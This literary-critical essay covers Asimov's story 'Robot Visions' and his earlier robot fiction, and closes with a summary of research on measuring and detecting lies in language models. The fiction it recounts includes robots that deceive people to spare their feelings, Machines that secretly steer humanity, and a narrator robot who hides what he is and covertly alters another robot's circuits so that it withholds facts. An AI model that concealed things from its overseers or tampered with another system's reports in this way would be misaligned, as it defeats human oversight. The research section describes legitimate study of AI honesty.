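# Isaac Asimov's short story "Robot Visions" (1990)

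## Lying robots and robot successors in Asimov's fiction before 1990

"Robot Visions" is a science fiction short story that the American writer Isaac Asimov (1920–1992) wrote for a 1990 collection of the same name. In it, a robot travels two hundred years into the future, and the narrator is not what he seems. Asimov had been writing about robots for half a century, and the story assumes readers know something about how his robots think. It also returns to two ideas he had explored since the 1940s: that a robot built to be safe might have good reason to deceive people, and that such robots might end up running human affairs or even take humanity's place.

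Asimov trained as a chemist, taking his doctorate at Columbia in 1948 and then teaching biochemistry at Boston University's medical school, according to Encyclopedia.com's entry on *I, Robot*. He had already written "Robbie", about a robot nursemaid, in May 1939, when he was nineteen. In the introduction to *Robot Visions* (1990), he said he had written at least thirty-five stories and five novels about robots. Nine of the early stories make up *I, Robot* (1950), which he framed as the reminiscences of Susan Calvin, a "robopsychologist" at the company that manufactures the robots.

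### Positronic brains and the Three Laws

Every one of these robots runs on a positronic brain, a spongy metal globe about as big as a human brain. Asimov cheerfully admitted in 1990 that the word was jargon. He needed something fast, compact and versatile, and nobody had yet built a computer. What matters for the plots is that the brain comes with three rules, the Three Laws of Robotics, which in paraphrase run:

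1. A robot must not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless obeying would break the First Law.
3. A robot must preserve itself, unless doing so would break the First or Second Law.

Asimov first spelled out all three Laws of Robotics in "Runaround", in the March 1942 issue of *Astounding Science Fiction*. SF Encyclopedia's *Asimov, Isaac* notes that he and his editor there, John W. Campbell, each gave the other most of the credit for them.

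The Laws are numbered in order of priority, but in practice they act as forces of varying strength. In "Runaround" the builders have strengthened the Third Law in an expensive robot. When someone casually orders it to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool, it circles the pool at the distance where obedience and self-preservation cancel out, until a man risks his life nearby and the First Law takes over. A conflict that a robot cannot resolve can permanently wreck its positronic brain.

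The philosopher Blum (2016) points out in *Robots, Slaves, and the Paradox of the Human Condition* how far these priorities favour people. Even the Third Law, which seems to protect the robot, puts human safety and human orders ahead of its survival. None of the Laws mentions honesty, however. A robot has to tell the truth only if someone orders it to, so truthfulness falls under the Second Law, and avoiding harm to a human takes priority over it. The Laws also leave "harm" and "human being" undefined, and much of Asimov's later plotting comes from that.

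### Robots that deceive

"Liar!" (1941) broadens the meaning of "harm". Herbie is a robot that can read minds because of an unknown error in its assembly. Calvin is in love with a colleague, Milton Ashe, and Herbie tells her that Ashe loves her too. Peter Bogert, a mathematician, wants Alfred Lanning's job as research director, and Herbie tells him that Lanning has already resigned and that Bogert will succeed him. Both claims are false. Ashe soon tells Calvin that he is marrying someone else, and Bogert loses his temper with Lanning and reveals what Herbie told him.

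Calvin confronts Herbie, who insists that the engagement is only a dream, and she realises why he has been lying. She explains to Bogert and Lanning that the First Law covers every sort of harm, including hurt feelings, a bruised ego and disappointed hopes, and that a robot that reads minds knows in advance which answers will hurt. Herbie therefore gives each person the answer that person wants. Ordering him to tell the truth does no good, because the First Law overrides the Second, which requires obedience. When Bogert and Lanning question him together, he falls silent, since any answer would hurt one of them. The two men want to know what went wrong in his assembly, but hearing it from a machine would wound their pride. Calvin destroys Herbie by repeating this dilemma, that he must tell them and must not tell them, until his brain breaks down.

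Herbie can read minds and has an absolute duty to prevent harm, so it is a little odd that he causes so much of it. The simplest reading is that he responds to the pain he can detect in the person in front of him, and gives little or no weight to the pain that will follow when the lie is discovered.

In "Evidence" (1946), it is unclear whether Stephen Byerley, a candidate for mayor, is a human being. A rival politician, Francis Quinn, claims that he is a robot because nobody has ever seen him eat or sleep. Lanning concedes that this is possible, because his company has grown human flesh and skin over a silicone skeleton. With a positronic brain available, making such a robot would take about two months. Byerley eats an apple that Calvin offers him, but she remarks that this proves nothing, since anyone who could make such a good copy would have made it able to eat.

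Quinn cannot settle the question by watching Byerley's behaviour either, because it could prove only that he is human. Breaking one of the Laws would prove this, but if he keeps them all he may be either a robot or a very good man, since the Laws are close to the principles of most ethical systems. At a rally a heckler dares Byerley to hit him. Byerley does, Calvin pronounces him human, and he wins the election. Afterwards she tells him privately that there is one case in which a robot could hit a man without breaking the First Law, which is if the man were another robot. Byerley has already admitted to her that the scene was a set-up and that his own people had spread the rumour that he was unable to hit anyone.

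More important for the later stories, Calvin thinks that a robot would make an ideal ruler and would step down after a decent term, because people would be hurt to learn that a robot had governed them. The First Law would then require it to hide that it was a robot, by the same reasoning that made Herbie lie. Calvin believes Byerley was a robot, but he had his body atomized, so nobody can check, and Asimov himself said in 1990 that the story leaves the matter unclear. SF Encyclopedia's *Robots* nevertheless takes him to be a robot who does the job far better than the man he replaces. Asimov also called Byerley his first step towards R. Daneel Olivaw, the robot detective of *The Caves of Steel* (1954) and its sequels. Daneel is what Asimov called a humaniform robot, one that looks and acts enough like a person to pass for one.

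In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), technicians at a military research base often have to work for short spells in mild radiation, and ordinary robots keep rushing in to drag them out. The government therefore has a few robots, the Nestors, secretly built with only half of the First Law: they may not harm a human, but they need not prevent harm. A tired physicist swears at one of them, Nestor 10, and tells him to go lose himself. The robot obeys by hiding among sixty-two outwardly identical robots on a cargo ship. When Calvin interviews all sixty-three, Nestor 10 lies and, like the others, denies having worked at the base.

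Bogert's explanation for the lie is dull but probably right. The order to get lost came with great force from the person best placed to give it, so no later order to tell the truth could cancel it. This follows from the Second Law, and would presumably have happened in much the same way with the First Law intact. Calvin suspects, more worryingly, that the robots feel superior to people and resent taking orders from them, and that Nestor 10 has begun to enjoy winning. Blum emphasizes how odd the order was, and that a robot can only hide in a crowd if it has some idea of itself as one of a group.

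Nestor 10's next actions fit Calvin's view better than Bogert's. Calvin drops a weight towards a man in a chair, diverting it at the last moment, to see which robot fails to jump up and save him. All sixty-three jump, Nestor 10 by choice and the rest by compulsion. She repeats the test after making the robots believe that lethal cables block their way, expecting the normal ones to try to save the man even though it would destroy them. None of them moves. One robot, evidently Nestor 10, had persuaded the others overnight that a robot destroyed on the way saves nobody. Finally Calvin sits in the chair herself and lies to the robots, saying that there are deadly gamma rays between her and them. The rays are harmless infrared. Nestor 10 has learned enough physics at the base to recognise them, forgets that the others can't, and starts forward. Once she has caught him, he moves to attack her.

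People at the company had already been hiding things. They had left serial numbers off the whole model line and conditioned the Nestors never to mention the change to outsiders.

In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the concealment is on a worldwide scale. Four enormous positronic computers, the Machines, plan the world economy. (Asimov saw no great difference between a computer and a robot that doesn't move.) Byerley, now World Co-ordinator, has noticed small failures: a steel company has overproduced by twenty thousand tons, a Mexican canal is two months late, and a Spanish mercury mine is in trouble. He suspects that the Society for Humanity, an association of powerful men who dislike the Machines, is ignoring the Machines' instructions.

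Calvin tells Byerley he has it backwards. The Machines treat each act of disobedience as data and adjust their next instructions to allow for it, so defying them achieves nothing. They cause the failures deliberately, to deprive members of the Society of their influence while hurting them as little as possible. Calvin rewords the First Law to say that a Machine must protect humanity from harm, because it works for everyone. Losing the Machines would harm humanity most, so they protect themselves first. When Byerley asked a Machine about the errors, it answered, "The matter admits of no explanation." Calvin takes this as a refusal to explain, because the explanation would hurt people's pride.

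So the Machines have the same motive as Herbie, though this time Calvin approves. Byerley calls the prospect horrible, and she calls it wonderful. She has little evidence, since members of the Society would also do badly under Byerley's own theory, because they ignore good advice. She concedes that her own explanation is a guess based on a lifetime's experience with robots. If she is right, the Machines would prevent anyone from ever confirming it.

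### Robots that take over

The Machines govern people without claiming to be people, but the robots in "—That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974) do make that claim. The title comes from the psalm that asks what man is. The robot company faces exclusion from Earth because the public won't accept its products, and its research director, Keith Harriman, builds two robots, George Nine and George Ten, with an unusual degree of judgment. He wants them to handle a problem with the Second Law, which requires robots to obey human beings. Children, fools and criminals are all human beings, and their orders may conflict with better ones. The Georges therefore learn to rank people by mind, character and knowledge, and to disregard superficial things like appearance.

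They do their job well, advising the company to win the public over with small robot animals too simple to need the Laws. The company then puts the two into storage. There they apply the criterion to everyone they have met, and each finds the other the best qualified. They conclude that they are human beings in the sense that matters, and that the Laws should put their kind ahead of people made of flesh.

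The First Law is unaltered in this story, and the Georges do not think they are breaking any Law. They have only taken the definition of "human being" further than Harriman intended. SF Encyclopedia pairs the story with "The Bicentennial Man" (1976) because both end by identifying the robot as thoroughly human, and it treats the two as completing the robot's rehabilitation in science fiction. That reading fits "The Bicentennial Man", whose hero spends two centuries winning human status and accepts death to get it, but it seems too generous to the Georges, who privately decide that they are human. Asimov printed the two stories together in *The Complete Robot* (1982) under the heading "Two Climaxes".

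The novel *Robots and Empire* (1985) uses both routes. On the planet Solaria, robots attack visitors because their makers have narrowed "human being" to mean someone who speaks with a Solarian accent. The main plot returns to Calvin's rewording of the First Law. Daneel comes to suspect that some rule must rank above the Three Laws. *The Fourth Robot Novel*, Fandomania's review of the book, traces this idea to the dying words of his human partner, Elijah Baley. Daneel calls the rule the Zeroth Law: a robot may not harm humanity, or let humanity come to harm through inaction. In 1950 Calvin had only inferred something like this from the Machines' behaviour, whereas Daneel reasons his way to it aloud. The Zeroth Law permits him to sacrifice individuals, which the First Law alone would not.

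His companion Giskard, a robot that can read and adjust minds and keeps this secret from nearly everyone, acts on it. Enemies of Earth plan to make the planet radioactive. According to Fandom's *R. Giskard Reventlov*, Giskard stops one of the plotters but lets another go ahead with a slower version, judging that the loss of Earth will push people out to settle the galaxy. He asks no one's permission and can't be certain that he is right, and the strain of acting on a guess about humanity's good destroys his brain. Human beings survive and spread, but most of them will never know that two robots made the decision about their home planet.

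### Asimov's account in 1990

Asimov looked back over these stories in the introduction to *Robot Visions*, beginning with the plot he had set out to avoid. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), the creature kills its maker's family, and in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), the source of the word "robot", the artificial workers wipe out the human race. Asimov wrote that by the 1930s he was tired of reading this plot. He thought of robots as machines that engineers would design with safety features. If those features were faulty or gave way under unexpected stress, the engineers would learn from the failure and build a better model. He observed that fire and cars also kill people, yet nobody proposes giving them up.

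Asimov may have exaggerated how common the old plot was. SF Encyclopedia finds little sign of it in the robot stories published around 1940, many of which were sympathetic or even sentimental, though its entry on Asimov credits the Laws with helping to end the portrayal of robots as metal monsters. He did name a couple of the sympathetic stories as exceptions.

Asimov added that his own robots had grown steadily better until they far surpassed human beings in ethics, with Daneel close to divine. But he had never meant to write only about saintly robots. While he was working on the introduction, a reader wrote to complain that one of his recent stories had shown the dangerous side of robots, and accused him of losing his nerve. Asimov replied that age had nothing to do with it and that the dangers had concerned him throughout his career. He cited "Little Lost Robot", then more than forty years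 old, as proof, since its villain is a robot.

The answer to the charge is fair, if slightly easy. Nestor 10 becomes dangerous after people have removed half of his First Law, so a defender of the Laws can blame that change. The Georges, whose First Law is intact, would have been a stronger example, but Asimov left their story out of the collection and did not mention it in the introduction.

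## The plot, publication and reviews of "Robot Visions"

Asimov wrote the story to open the collection. It begins in 2030, which the narrator calls a harsh time to be alive. The text that Wu (1993) reprinted in *Predator* is under six thousand words, and a good part of it is committee discussion. The narrator introduces himself as a very junior member of the Temporal Group, a couple of dozen physicists who are trying to build a time machine. He calls them the Temporalists but never names himself or any of the others, explaining that it does not matter to the story which of them is speaking.

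### Sending Archie to 2230

Although the narrator is not a physicist, two of his remarks proved very important. One concerned the Earth's motion. The Earth moves about 2.5 million kilometres along its orbit in a day, so someone who travelled only through time would come out in empty space. This remark led the Temporalists to "virtual paths in time", which keep the traveller on Earth. The other led them to conclude that nobody can travel into the past, because the past is fixed and any visit would change something there and so alter the present. A traveller can go to the future and come back, since the future is not fixed.

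This reasoning has a gap, because for people in 2230, a traveller who goes home to 2030 is going into the past. Asimov does not address this, and the plot doesn't really need him to. It relies on the idea of an open future that people can ruin by meddling with it.

The Temporalists have already sent objects and animals a few minutes or days ahead, and these reappeared unharmed. Now they want to look at least two hundred years ahead to find out whether humanity will survive. The Temporalist who suggests this thinks the chances are poor, since living conditions and the environment have been getting worse for a century. Another would rather not know. A third replies that if the news is bad, they can make shorter trips to find out what went wrong and try to prevent it, a sensible plan that they are later too frightened to carry out.

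Nobody is keen to go. The machine has not harmed any animal, but a human brain is far more complex, and each Temporalist feels slightly too valuable to risk. The narrator is about to raise his hand when one of them impatiently tells him that even he is too valuable. They choose RG-32, an old-fashioned metal robot known as Archie, because he is easy to replace, feels no fear, will follow orders and can be expected to tell the truth.

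The briefing drags on because the Temporalists keep thinking of new difficulties. English may have changed beyond recognition. The people of the future may be hostile, or may destroy the machine without knowing what it is. Someone proposes a time machine small enough to carry in one's clothes, and someone else snaps that they would reach 2230 before they finished designing it. They discuss the chance of losing Archie in front of him, which doesn't trouble him because he is under orders.

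They have also agreed to announce nothing until they succeed, because the experiments are expensive and a public failure could end the project.

At a guarded site in semi-desert country, Archie raises a hand inside the machine, and the machine flickers. To the people watching, he has barely left. But the machine has faded, and his finish is dull and slightly uneven, as if he had bumped into things. He looks around as though he half remembers the place and tells them he has been away for five years. One Temporalist finds this encouraging, reasoning that Archie would not have needed five years to notice that the world was in ruins.

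### Archie's report

Archie reports that society in 2230 is intact and working well. His hosts took him all over the globe and showed him everything he asked to see. They have replanted the forests and used genetic engineering to bring back lost wildlife from related species in zoos and homes. Pollution is gone. There are no big cities, because people live spread out and rely on an intricate communication network. People also live on the Moon and in settlements orbiting the Earth and Mars. Archie spent two months on the Moon and one in a settlement orbiting Mars. People still disagree about what to do with Mars itself, and some would like to seed it with simple life and then leave it alone.

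The Temporalists find this harder to believe than bad news. One suspects Archie of lying to spare their feelings, as a robot might under the First Law, but they test him immediately and find that he is not. When they ask about population, he says that just under 1 billion people live on Earth in 2230 and another 150 million in space. Earth in 2030 has nearly 10 billion, half of them in serious misery. Archie had asked his hosts in 2230 what happened to the other nine billion, and they told him only that it was "a sad time".

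A Temporalist of African origin coldly asks Archie what kind of people he saw, obviously wanting to know whether one race had survived by killing the rest. Archie says that skin colour and hair were as varied as in 2030, and that he saw no sign of genocide, crime, war or repression. People seemed taller, younger and stronger, and nobody was ill.

His hosts had apparently been expecting him because of some distant rumour, but they would not say how they knew. They told him clearly that they had no record of any earlier visitor from the past, and that they believed any further investigation of the years in between would change the future.

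That ends the plan for shorter trips. The Temporalists reason that the future has turned out well, apparently without further visits, and that anything they do now might spoil it. They fear that the sad time might still come, and be worse, with no happy ending after it. They decide to stop experimenting and announce that the project has failed. One calls this unbearable. Another objects that the people of 2230 knew about Archie, so somebody must have reported a success, but a colleague answers that a leak would explain a rumour. The narrator compares them to the biologists who voted to restrict early genetic engineering for fear of releasing a plague.

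The decision is strange because these people began by wanting to save humanity from disaster and have just learned that the population will fall by roughly nine-tenths, yet they give up their only means of finding out why. Asimov makes it believable by having them talk each other into it over several days, with growing dread. The narrator thinks they wanted to believe the good news against their own common sense.

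### The narrator's letter

A few days later the narrator questions Archie alone. He learns that the people of 2230 were amused by Archie and had no robots themselves, since they needed no "metal caricatures of humanity". They were rather fond of the past and had restored all of Manhattan as a museum. They led Archie around it for hours, asking whether the details were right, though he had never been to Manhattan. They thought the people of 2030 had been unwise but had laid a firm base for what came later. When the narrator asks about small children, Archie says he never saw one and nobody mentioned any.

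The narrator then adjusts Archie so that he will not repeat certain things if the Temporalists question him again. The narrator concludes that human beings will have died out and that the kind people of 2230 are humaniform robots, too lifelike for Archie to tell the difference. He tells no one, but writes the account that makes up the story and plans to hide it so that it is opened only in two hundred years, shortly before Archie is due. In it, he asks the robots of that time to treat Archie well and to send him home with only the information that will make the Temporalists stop.

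The title is plural because the story contains two robots' visions. Archie's is of a human race that has become good, and the narrator offers what he calls "my own improvement of it". The narrator writes that he is sure he is right because he is in a unique position to know: "Because, you see, I, too, am a robot." In the last sentence he adds that he is the first humaniform robot, and that the future of humanity depends on him and on others like him yet to be built.

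### Clues to what the narrator is

Asimov prepares for this from the first page. The narrator asks what he is doing among such people when he is not a physicist but "merely a—? Well, merely a merely." He begins the same phrase twice more and breaks off each time. On a first reading he sounds like an embarrassed technician. The trick is a bit conspicuous, though, and readers of a robot story collection may well guess how the phrase ends.

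The narrator's urge to volunteer is a better clue, because it passes as modesty. He attributes it to "some sort of instinctive feeling" that he ought to serve the others, and is surprised that he didn't think of Archie first. Under the First Law, a robot could hardly stand by while a human being took a dangerous trip. The reply that even he is too valuable seems rude when he appears to be a junior colleague, but on rereading it is a reasonable remark about an expensive prototype. That would mean the Temporalists know what he is. The ending also suggests this, since he says they look down on him because he is a robot, though he never says that they know.

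The narrator's manners also resemble a robot's. He wants to ask whether anyone else saw the machine flicker, but he doesn't like to address the Temporalists unless they speak to him first. A few paragraphs later Archie, just back from the future, waits for someone to question him, and the narrator calls this "robotic politeness", apparently without noticing that he behaves the same way. The narrator is also delighted to be allowed to go on working after others took the credit for his ideas, though most junior scientists would not be.

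The narrator understands positronic circuits well enough to alter Archie without anyone suspecting, though his job doesn't call for that knowledge. The other Temporalists treat robots as black boxes, giving them orders and sending them for repair. The narrator doesn't explain his expertise until the end of the story.

The neatest clue that the narrator is a robot is easy to miss. He says he won't identify which Temporalist is speaking, except for himself and "one other", and that the reader will see why. The other is Archie, also a robot, so the robots are the only speakers a reader can tell apart.

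Asimov mostly avoids having the narrator lie about what he is. The narrator truthfully says that Archie took him for a man, but never says that he is one. He comes closest to a false statement near the end, when he writes of "we 'real' human beings", though he puts "real" in quotation marks. Asimov does seem to make one mistake, since the narrator opens by explaining the Temporalists to readers too busy surviving in 2030 to follow the news, but says a page or so later that he is writing only for the planet's future inhabitants.

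### Publication and reviews

Roc published the collection in April 1990. The first printing was an $18.95 hardcover with 482 numbered pages and illustrations by Ralph McQuarrie, according to Author Wars' *Robot Visions*, a bibliographic listing. The jacket advertises thirty-six stories and essays, but according to the listing there are only thirty-five, eighteen of them stories. The listing also includes a British edition, published by Victor Gollancz the same year.

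Asimov did little to promote the title story. In the introduction, he discussed the robot stories he considered notable, then listed nine others in the book that he thought were no worse but added nothing new. "Robot Visions" was one of the nine, and he said only that he had written it for the collection.

Reviewers paid the story even less attention. Publishers Weekly's *Robot Visions* (1990), a short notice dated 31 March, announced the book as the launch of Roc, a new science fiction imprint. It said the stories from 1940 to 1960 remained among the best loved in the field, chose "Little Lost Robot" as the best of them, and praised "The Bicentennial Man". It did not mention the title story. When the paperback came out, Publishers Weekly's *Robot Visions* (1991) only repeated the praise for the early stories.

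Penguin Random House dates that paperback to 5 March 1991. The story then appeared in the April issue of *Isaac Asimov's Science Fiction Magazine*. Author Wars lists a nomination for best short story in the magazine's annual readers' poll, without giving a year. The nomination probably followed the reprint, in which case the story lost to Geoffrey Landis's "A Walk in the Sun". Asimov had won the same category in 1987 with "Robot Dreams", the title story of the companion collection.

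The magazine printing is also the only one listed in ITTDB's *Robot Visions*, an entry in a database of time-travel fiction. According to its summary, mankind's future looks good to "almost all" of those involved.

William F. Wu discussed the story in 1993, the year after Asimov died, in his foreword to *Predator*, the first novel in the series *Isaac Asimov's Robots in Time*. He also printed "Robot Visions" at the back of the book. Wu observed that most writers who ask whether a time traveller will alter events send the traveller into the past, while Asimov asked the question about the future. H. G. Wells had sent a traveller to the future in *The Time Machine* as a warning to Victorian England, but Wu pointed out that Wells did not really consider whether the traveller's report would itself change that future.

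Wu also described two theories of history. In one, only large forces such as technology, economics and religion decide its direction, and in the other any event, however small, affects everything after it. He did not say which applies to "Robot Visions", but the Temporalists clearly hold the second, since they dare not interfere even by the thickness of a fingernail.

This is a good account of the middle of the story, but it leaves out the ending, perhaps because Wu did not want to spoil it for readers who had the text at hand. The pairing is also slightly comic, because in Wu's novel a robot escapes to the age of the dinosaurs, a journey that Asimov's Temporalists have shown to be impossible.

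John Jenkins, who reviews all of Asimov's work on the website Asimov Reviews, did not like the story. He called it overlong and thought it typical of Asimov's later robot fiction in blurring the line between people and robots. He preferred "—That Thou Art Mindful of Him", which is also about humanity being replaced by its creations. He thought "Robot Visions" suffered from appearing so close to "Robbie" and "Reason" in this collection. He also said that it appears only there, which is wrong, since both the magazine and Wu had reprinted it.

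The complaint about length is fair for the briefing scene, most of which has no bearing on what follows. The comparison with the 1974 story is also partly fair. The two Georges reason aloud, so the reader can judge each step, whereas the narrator of "Robot Visions" reasons alone and nobody answers him. But he also has something to hide, and the Georges' story has no equivalent of that. Jenkins says that the humaniform robot "overhears" Archie's report, which understates the humaniform's role. He is in the room throughout and gets the most revealing answers by asking his own questions.

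Later reviews of the collection are divided about Asimov and mostly brief about this story. Gregg Thurlbeck, in Rambles' *Robot Visions* (2008), complained of cardboard characters whose clumsy dialogue leads up to a punchline that readers soon forget. He did not discuss the title story, but he could have used it as an example. Its physicists are as flat as any characters Asimov wrote, though here he had a reason. A blogger's *Robot Visions By Isaac Asimov* (2016) called the title story "sort of a dull story" to begin a book with, but thought that the first-person narration worked well and served the twist. That seems about right, since little happens in the story and much of the pleasure comes from rereading it once you know who is talking.

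The warmest response came from James Wallace Harris, who listened to the audiobook and wrote about it for Classics of Science Fiction in December 2019. He had long thought of Asimov as a so-so writer of sentimental robot tales, but he changed his mind. He wrote that he could tell Asimov loved his robots, especially in "The Bicentennial Man" and "Robot Visions". He did not think Asimov had foreseen what intelligent machines would be like.

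Even devoted Asimov fans can miss "Robot Visions". *A List in Time by Design* (October 2025), by a writer of fan fiction based on his time-travel novel *The End of Eternity*, was meant to cover all of his time-travel stories. It gives most of them at least a paragraph, but its entire comment on this one is "I have not read 'Robot Visions'."

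## Who deceives whom in the story

Archie never lies in the story, before or after his journey, though readers of "Liar!" have reason to suspect him, as one of the Temporalists does. He brings astonishingly good news to frightened people, and the First Law might make him do so whatever he had seen. If the narrator is right about 2230, Archie's hosts misled him and he honestly reports what he saw and heard. The narrator then makes sure that Archie keeps part of what he knows to himself.

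### The test of Archie's honesty

The Temporalist tells Archie that he may have seen a ruined Earth and be hiding it for fear that the truth would drive them to despair or suicide, and orders him to be truthful. The order helps as little as it did with Herbie, but Archie calmly says that they can check his positronic brain, where the potentials would be abnormal if he were lying for any motive.

They check immediately and forbid him to speak meanwhile. Potentiometers, which measure voltages, record the state of his brain, and a computer analyses the readings. He is entirely normal, so he cannot be lying.

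This establishes that Archie is honest, but not that what he says is true. The Temporalists had doubted both, and they first suspected that he was mistaken or confused. Although the test deals only with lying, nobody suggests afterwards that he might be mistaken.

The Temporalists also run the test rather early, after Archie has told them about the forests and the wildlife but before he tells them about the cities, the population or the questions that his hosts refused to answer. They never repeat it, though careful investigators would have left the instruments connected. Asimov probably meant readers to regard Archie's honesty as settled, and nothing later counts against it.

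Archie is wrong about who his hosts were, according to the narrator's theory. The narrator thinks it was a mistake to send him. Archie is a primitive robot who takes anyone who looks like a person for a person, and his circuits oblige him to see all human beings as civilised and humane, even godlike. The narrator mentions this to explain why such a noble society did not surprise Archie, but it also makes Archie a poor witness to whether people have improved. His reports of forests and Moon settlements are more reliable than his report that everyone was kind.

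Even before the twist, the story shows that Archie cannot recognise a humaniform robot. The narrator, after questioning him alone, remarks that Archie knows nothing of academic rank and speaks to him as he would to any other man and master. On a first reading, this is a small joke about snobbery among physicists. Once the narrator reveals that he is the first humaniform robot ever built, the remark proves that Archie spoke to one face to face and noticed nothing. Archie would hardly have done better at recognising models with two more centuries of development.

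### What the people of 2230 tell him

If the people of 2230 are humaniform robots, they mislead Archie almost entirely with true statements. It is true that they do not need metal caricatures of humanity, since they are much better copies, and that there was a sad time. Archie first says that these people had no robots. When the narrator asks whether he means robots of any kind, Archie answers that they told him there was nothing like him. That would be true in a world populated by humaniform robots, and Archie seems to have widened it, in good faith, into the false claim that there were no robots.

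The narrator later writes that the people of 2230 boasted of having no robots. If they were robots themselves, as he believes, the boast was a lie unless they had stopped thinking of themselves as robots. He may only be repeating Archie's loose summary.

On other subjects they refuse to answer. Archie thought it rude to ask whether they had been expecting him, but he asked because he was under orders to find out all he could. They didn't answer, and he tells a Temporalist that they left many other questions unanswered too. But he is sure that they kept no part of the Earth secret from him. He is probably right, but if they were hiding only what they themselves were, they could safely show him every place on it.

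Their warning against investigating the years in between is true by the story's own rules. They may have wanted to protect the people of 2030 from a worse disaster, but they would have given the same warning if they wanted to protect themselves.

The Temporalists realize that someone has chosen what they hear. When Archie admits how many questions went unanswered, one of them says that something must be wrong. Later, another points out that the people of 2230 told Archie only what they wanted him to pass on, and finds this comforting. If they knew that Archie would report back and chose his information accordingly, then events must still be on course. This reasoning assumes that whoever chose the information had the interests of the people of 2030 at heart, which nobody questions.

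The Temporalists are the only characters who plan to lie outright, by announcing that the project has failed.

### The altering of Archie

The narrator tells the Temporalists nothing false, at least in the scenes he describes. He keeps his conclusion to himself, partly because he fears they would destroy every robot in the world. He can do this easily because they scarcely notice him and never ask what he thinks. He watches with interest while they test Archie. If his own brain works on the same principles, they could later have tested him with the same instruments, but they would have had to think of questioning him first.

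The narrator does more than keep silent. He adjusts Archie's positronic circuits so that Archie will leave certain things out without knowing it. If the narrator had ordered him not to mention them, Archie would have known he was holding something back and might have admitted it under questioning.

Asimov doesn't say how the altered Archie would do in a second lie test. Presumably he would pass, since he would believe he was answering in full. The narrator never lists the forbidden facts, but the absence of children and of visible robots must be among them, because this absence led him to his conclusion.

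The Temporalists have already decided to end the project by the time the narrator talks to Archie, so none of this causes them to stop. The narrator doubts that they will question Archie again, now that they are afraid of interfering with time, but he makes the alteration in case they change their minds.

### The letter and the loop

On the narrator's theory, the project ends because of the letter that makes up the story, even though he writes it after the decision. The sequence runs in a circle:

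1. The narrator writes his account in 2030 and hides it for two hundred years.
2. The humaniform robots of 2230 read it and learn that Archie is coming, who sent him and what his report has to achieve.
3. They welcome him, show him their world and keep back anything that would reveal what they are.
4. Archie returns to 2030 and honestly reports what he saw and heard.
5. The Temporalists are afraid of spoiling a good future and give up time travel.
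6. With nobody interfering, history runs on to 2230, where the robots open the letter.

The loop accounts for some odd details in Archie's report. His hosts seemed to expect him because they had read about him, and they refused to say how they knew because that would have revealed everything.

It also leaves a small puzzle, because nobody in the loop ever chooses which facts to tell Archie. The letter contains Archie's report, so the robots of 2230 don't have to work out which facts will stop the Temporalists. They can read in the letter what they are going to tell him and repeat it. The narrator, in turn, knows what they told Archie only because Archie came back and reported it.

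It is harder to say whether the loop is secure. The narrator writes the letter to make sure that Archie's vision and his own come about, which makes sense only if they might not. Under the rules he gives at the beginning, the future is not fixed, which is why the Temporalists panic. The loop could therefore break if somebody found the letter early, if it did not survive the catastrophe, or if the robots of 2230 read it and decided that the people of 2030 deserve the truth.

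If the robots of 2230 told Archie the truth, he would take a different report back to 2030. But by 2230 the year 2030 is in the past, which the narrator says nobody can change, and the Temporalists of 2030 have already heard the comforting version. If that is settled, the robots have to give Archie that version, and the future is fixed at least that far. If the future is open, Archie saw only one possible future, and the narrator's letter is a gamble. The narrator needs the future to be open enough for his letter to matter and fixed enough for him to rely on what Archie saw, and Asimov's rules don't obviously allow both.

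### Honesty and lie detection in AI models

AI safety researchers do not seem to have written about this story, but some have drawn the same distinction between honesty and accuracy. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) argues that many supposed tests of honesty in language models, the systems behind chatbots, measure how accurate a model's answers are, so a more accurate model looks more honest even if it is just as likely to lie.

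In each of their benchmark's 1,500 examples, a prompt pressures the model to make a false statement about something checkable, such as the American poverty rate in 2020. The researchers also ask the model about the same fact several times without pressure, and treat a consistent answer as its belief. They count a statement made under pressure as a lie if it contradicts that belief. They measure accuracy separately, by comparing the belief with the truth.

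They ran the benchmark on thirty models, which newer ones have since overtaken. None of the models shown in the results was clearly honest in more than 46 per cent of examples. Among ten prominent models they listed, Grok 2 lied most often, in 63 per cent of examples, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet least often, in about 27 per cent. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were much more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). The individual rates are approximate, because another language model scored the answers and agreed with human labels on only 86 per cent of a sample of 150.

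In these terms, Archie is honest but inaccurate. The people of 2230 would score well on the benchmark despite their evasions, because it counts only false statements as lies and records evasive answers separately. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools, fits their methods better because it covers concealment and equivocation as well as falsification.

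Researchers also have a rough equivalent of the Temporalists' potentiometers. They train a small program, called a probe, to tell lies from honest statements using a language model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes the easiest case for such a detector as a model with an internal "deception" feature that has to switch on whenever it deceives or lies. A positronic brain is designed to work this way, at least for lies, but nobody has shown that language models do.

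Evaluating a probe is difficult because researchers need models that really are lying. A model that has learned to repeat a falsehood may believe it, or may have no belief about it. To address this, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained thirteen models to hide something and kept only answers where the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the truth. They compared these with models that were only prompted to lie. With lies and honest answers weighted equally, three of their four detectors had a median accuracy between 81 and 85 per cent on prompted lies, but between 50 and 65 per cent on the trained liars, where guessing would score 50. The fourth detector, a language model that read the written reasoning, reached 82 per cent on the trained liars, partly because the researchers had selected lies that were visible in that reasoning.

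In October 2026, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reported considerably better results on seven models of the same kind that lied and an eighth of the team's own. The team trained larger probes on about 163,000 conversations, some containing falsehoods. Each of the eight models had a hidden goal and denied it. Another model could truthfully give the same denial, so the wording alone cannot show whether it is a lie. The researchers scored the probes by how often they would rank a random lie above a random honest answer, where chance would give 50 per cent. The probes scored between 90 and 99.7 per cent on five models, just over 80 on two, and only 63 on the last.

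This is impressive, though asking the model may work nearly as well. The researchers also asked the model whether it had answered truthfully and, without letting it choose a reply, measured how strongly it leaned towards admitting the lie. Across the eight models, this method had a median score of 91.3 per cent, compared with 90.8 per cent for one of their best probes.

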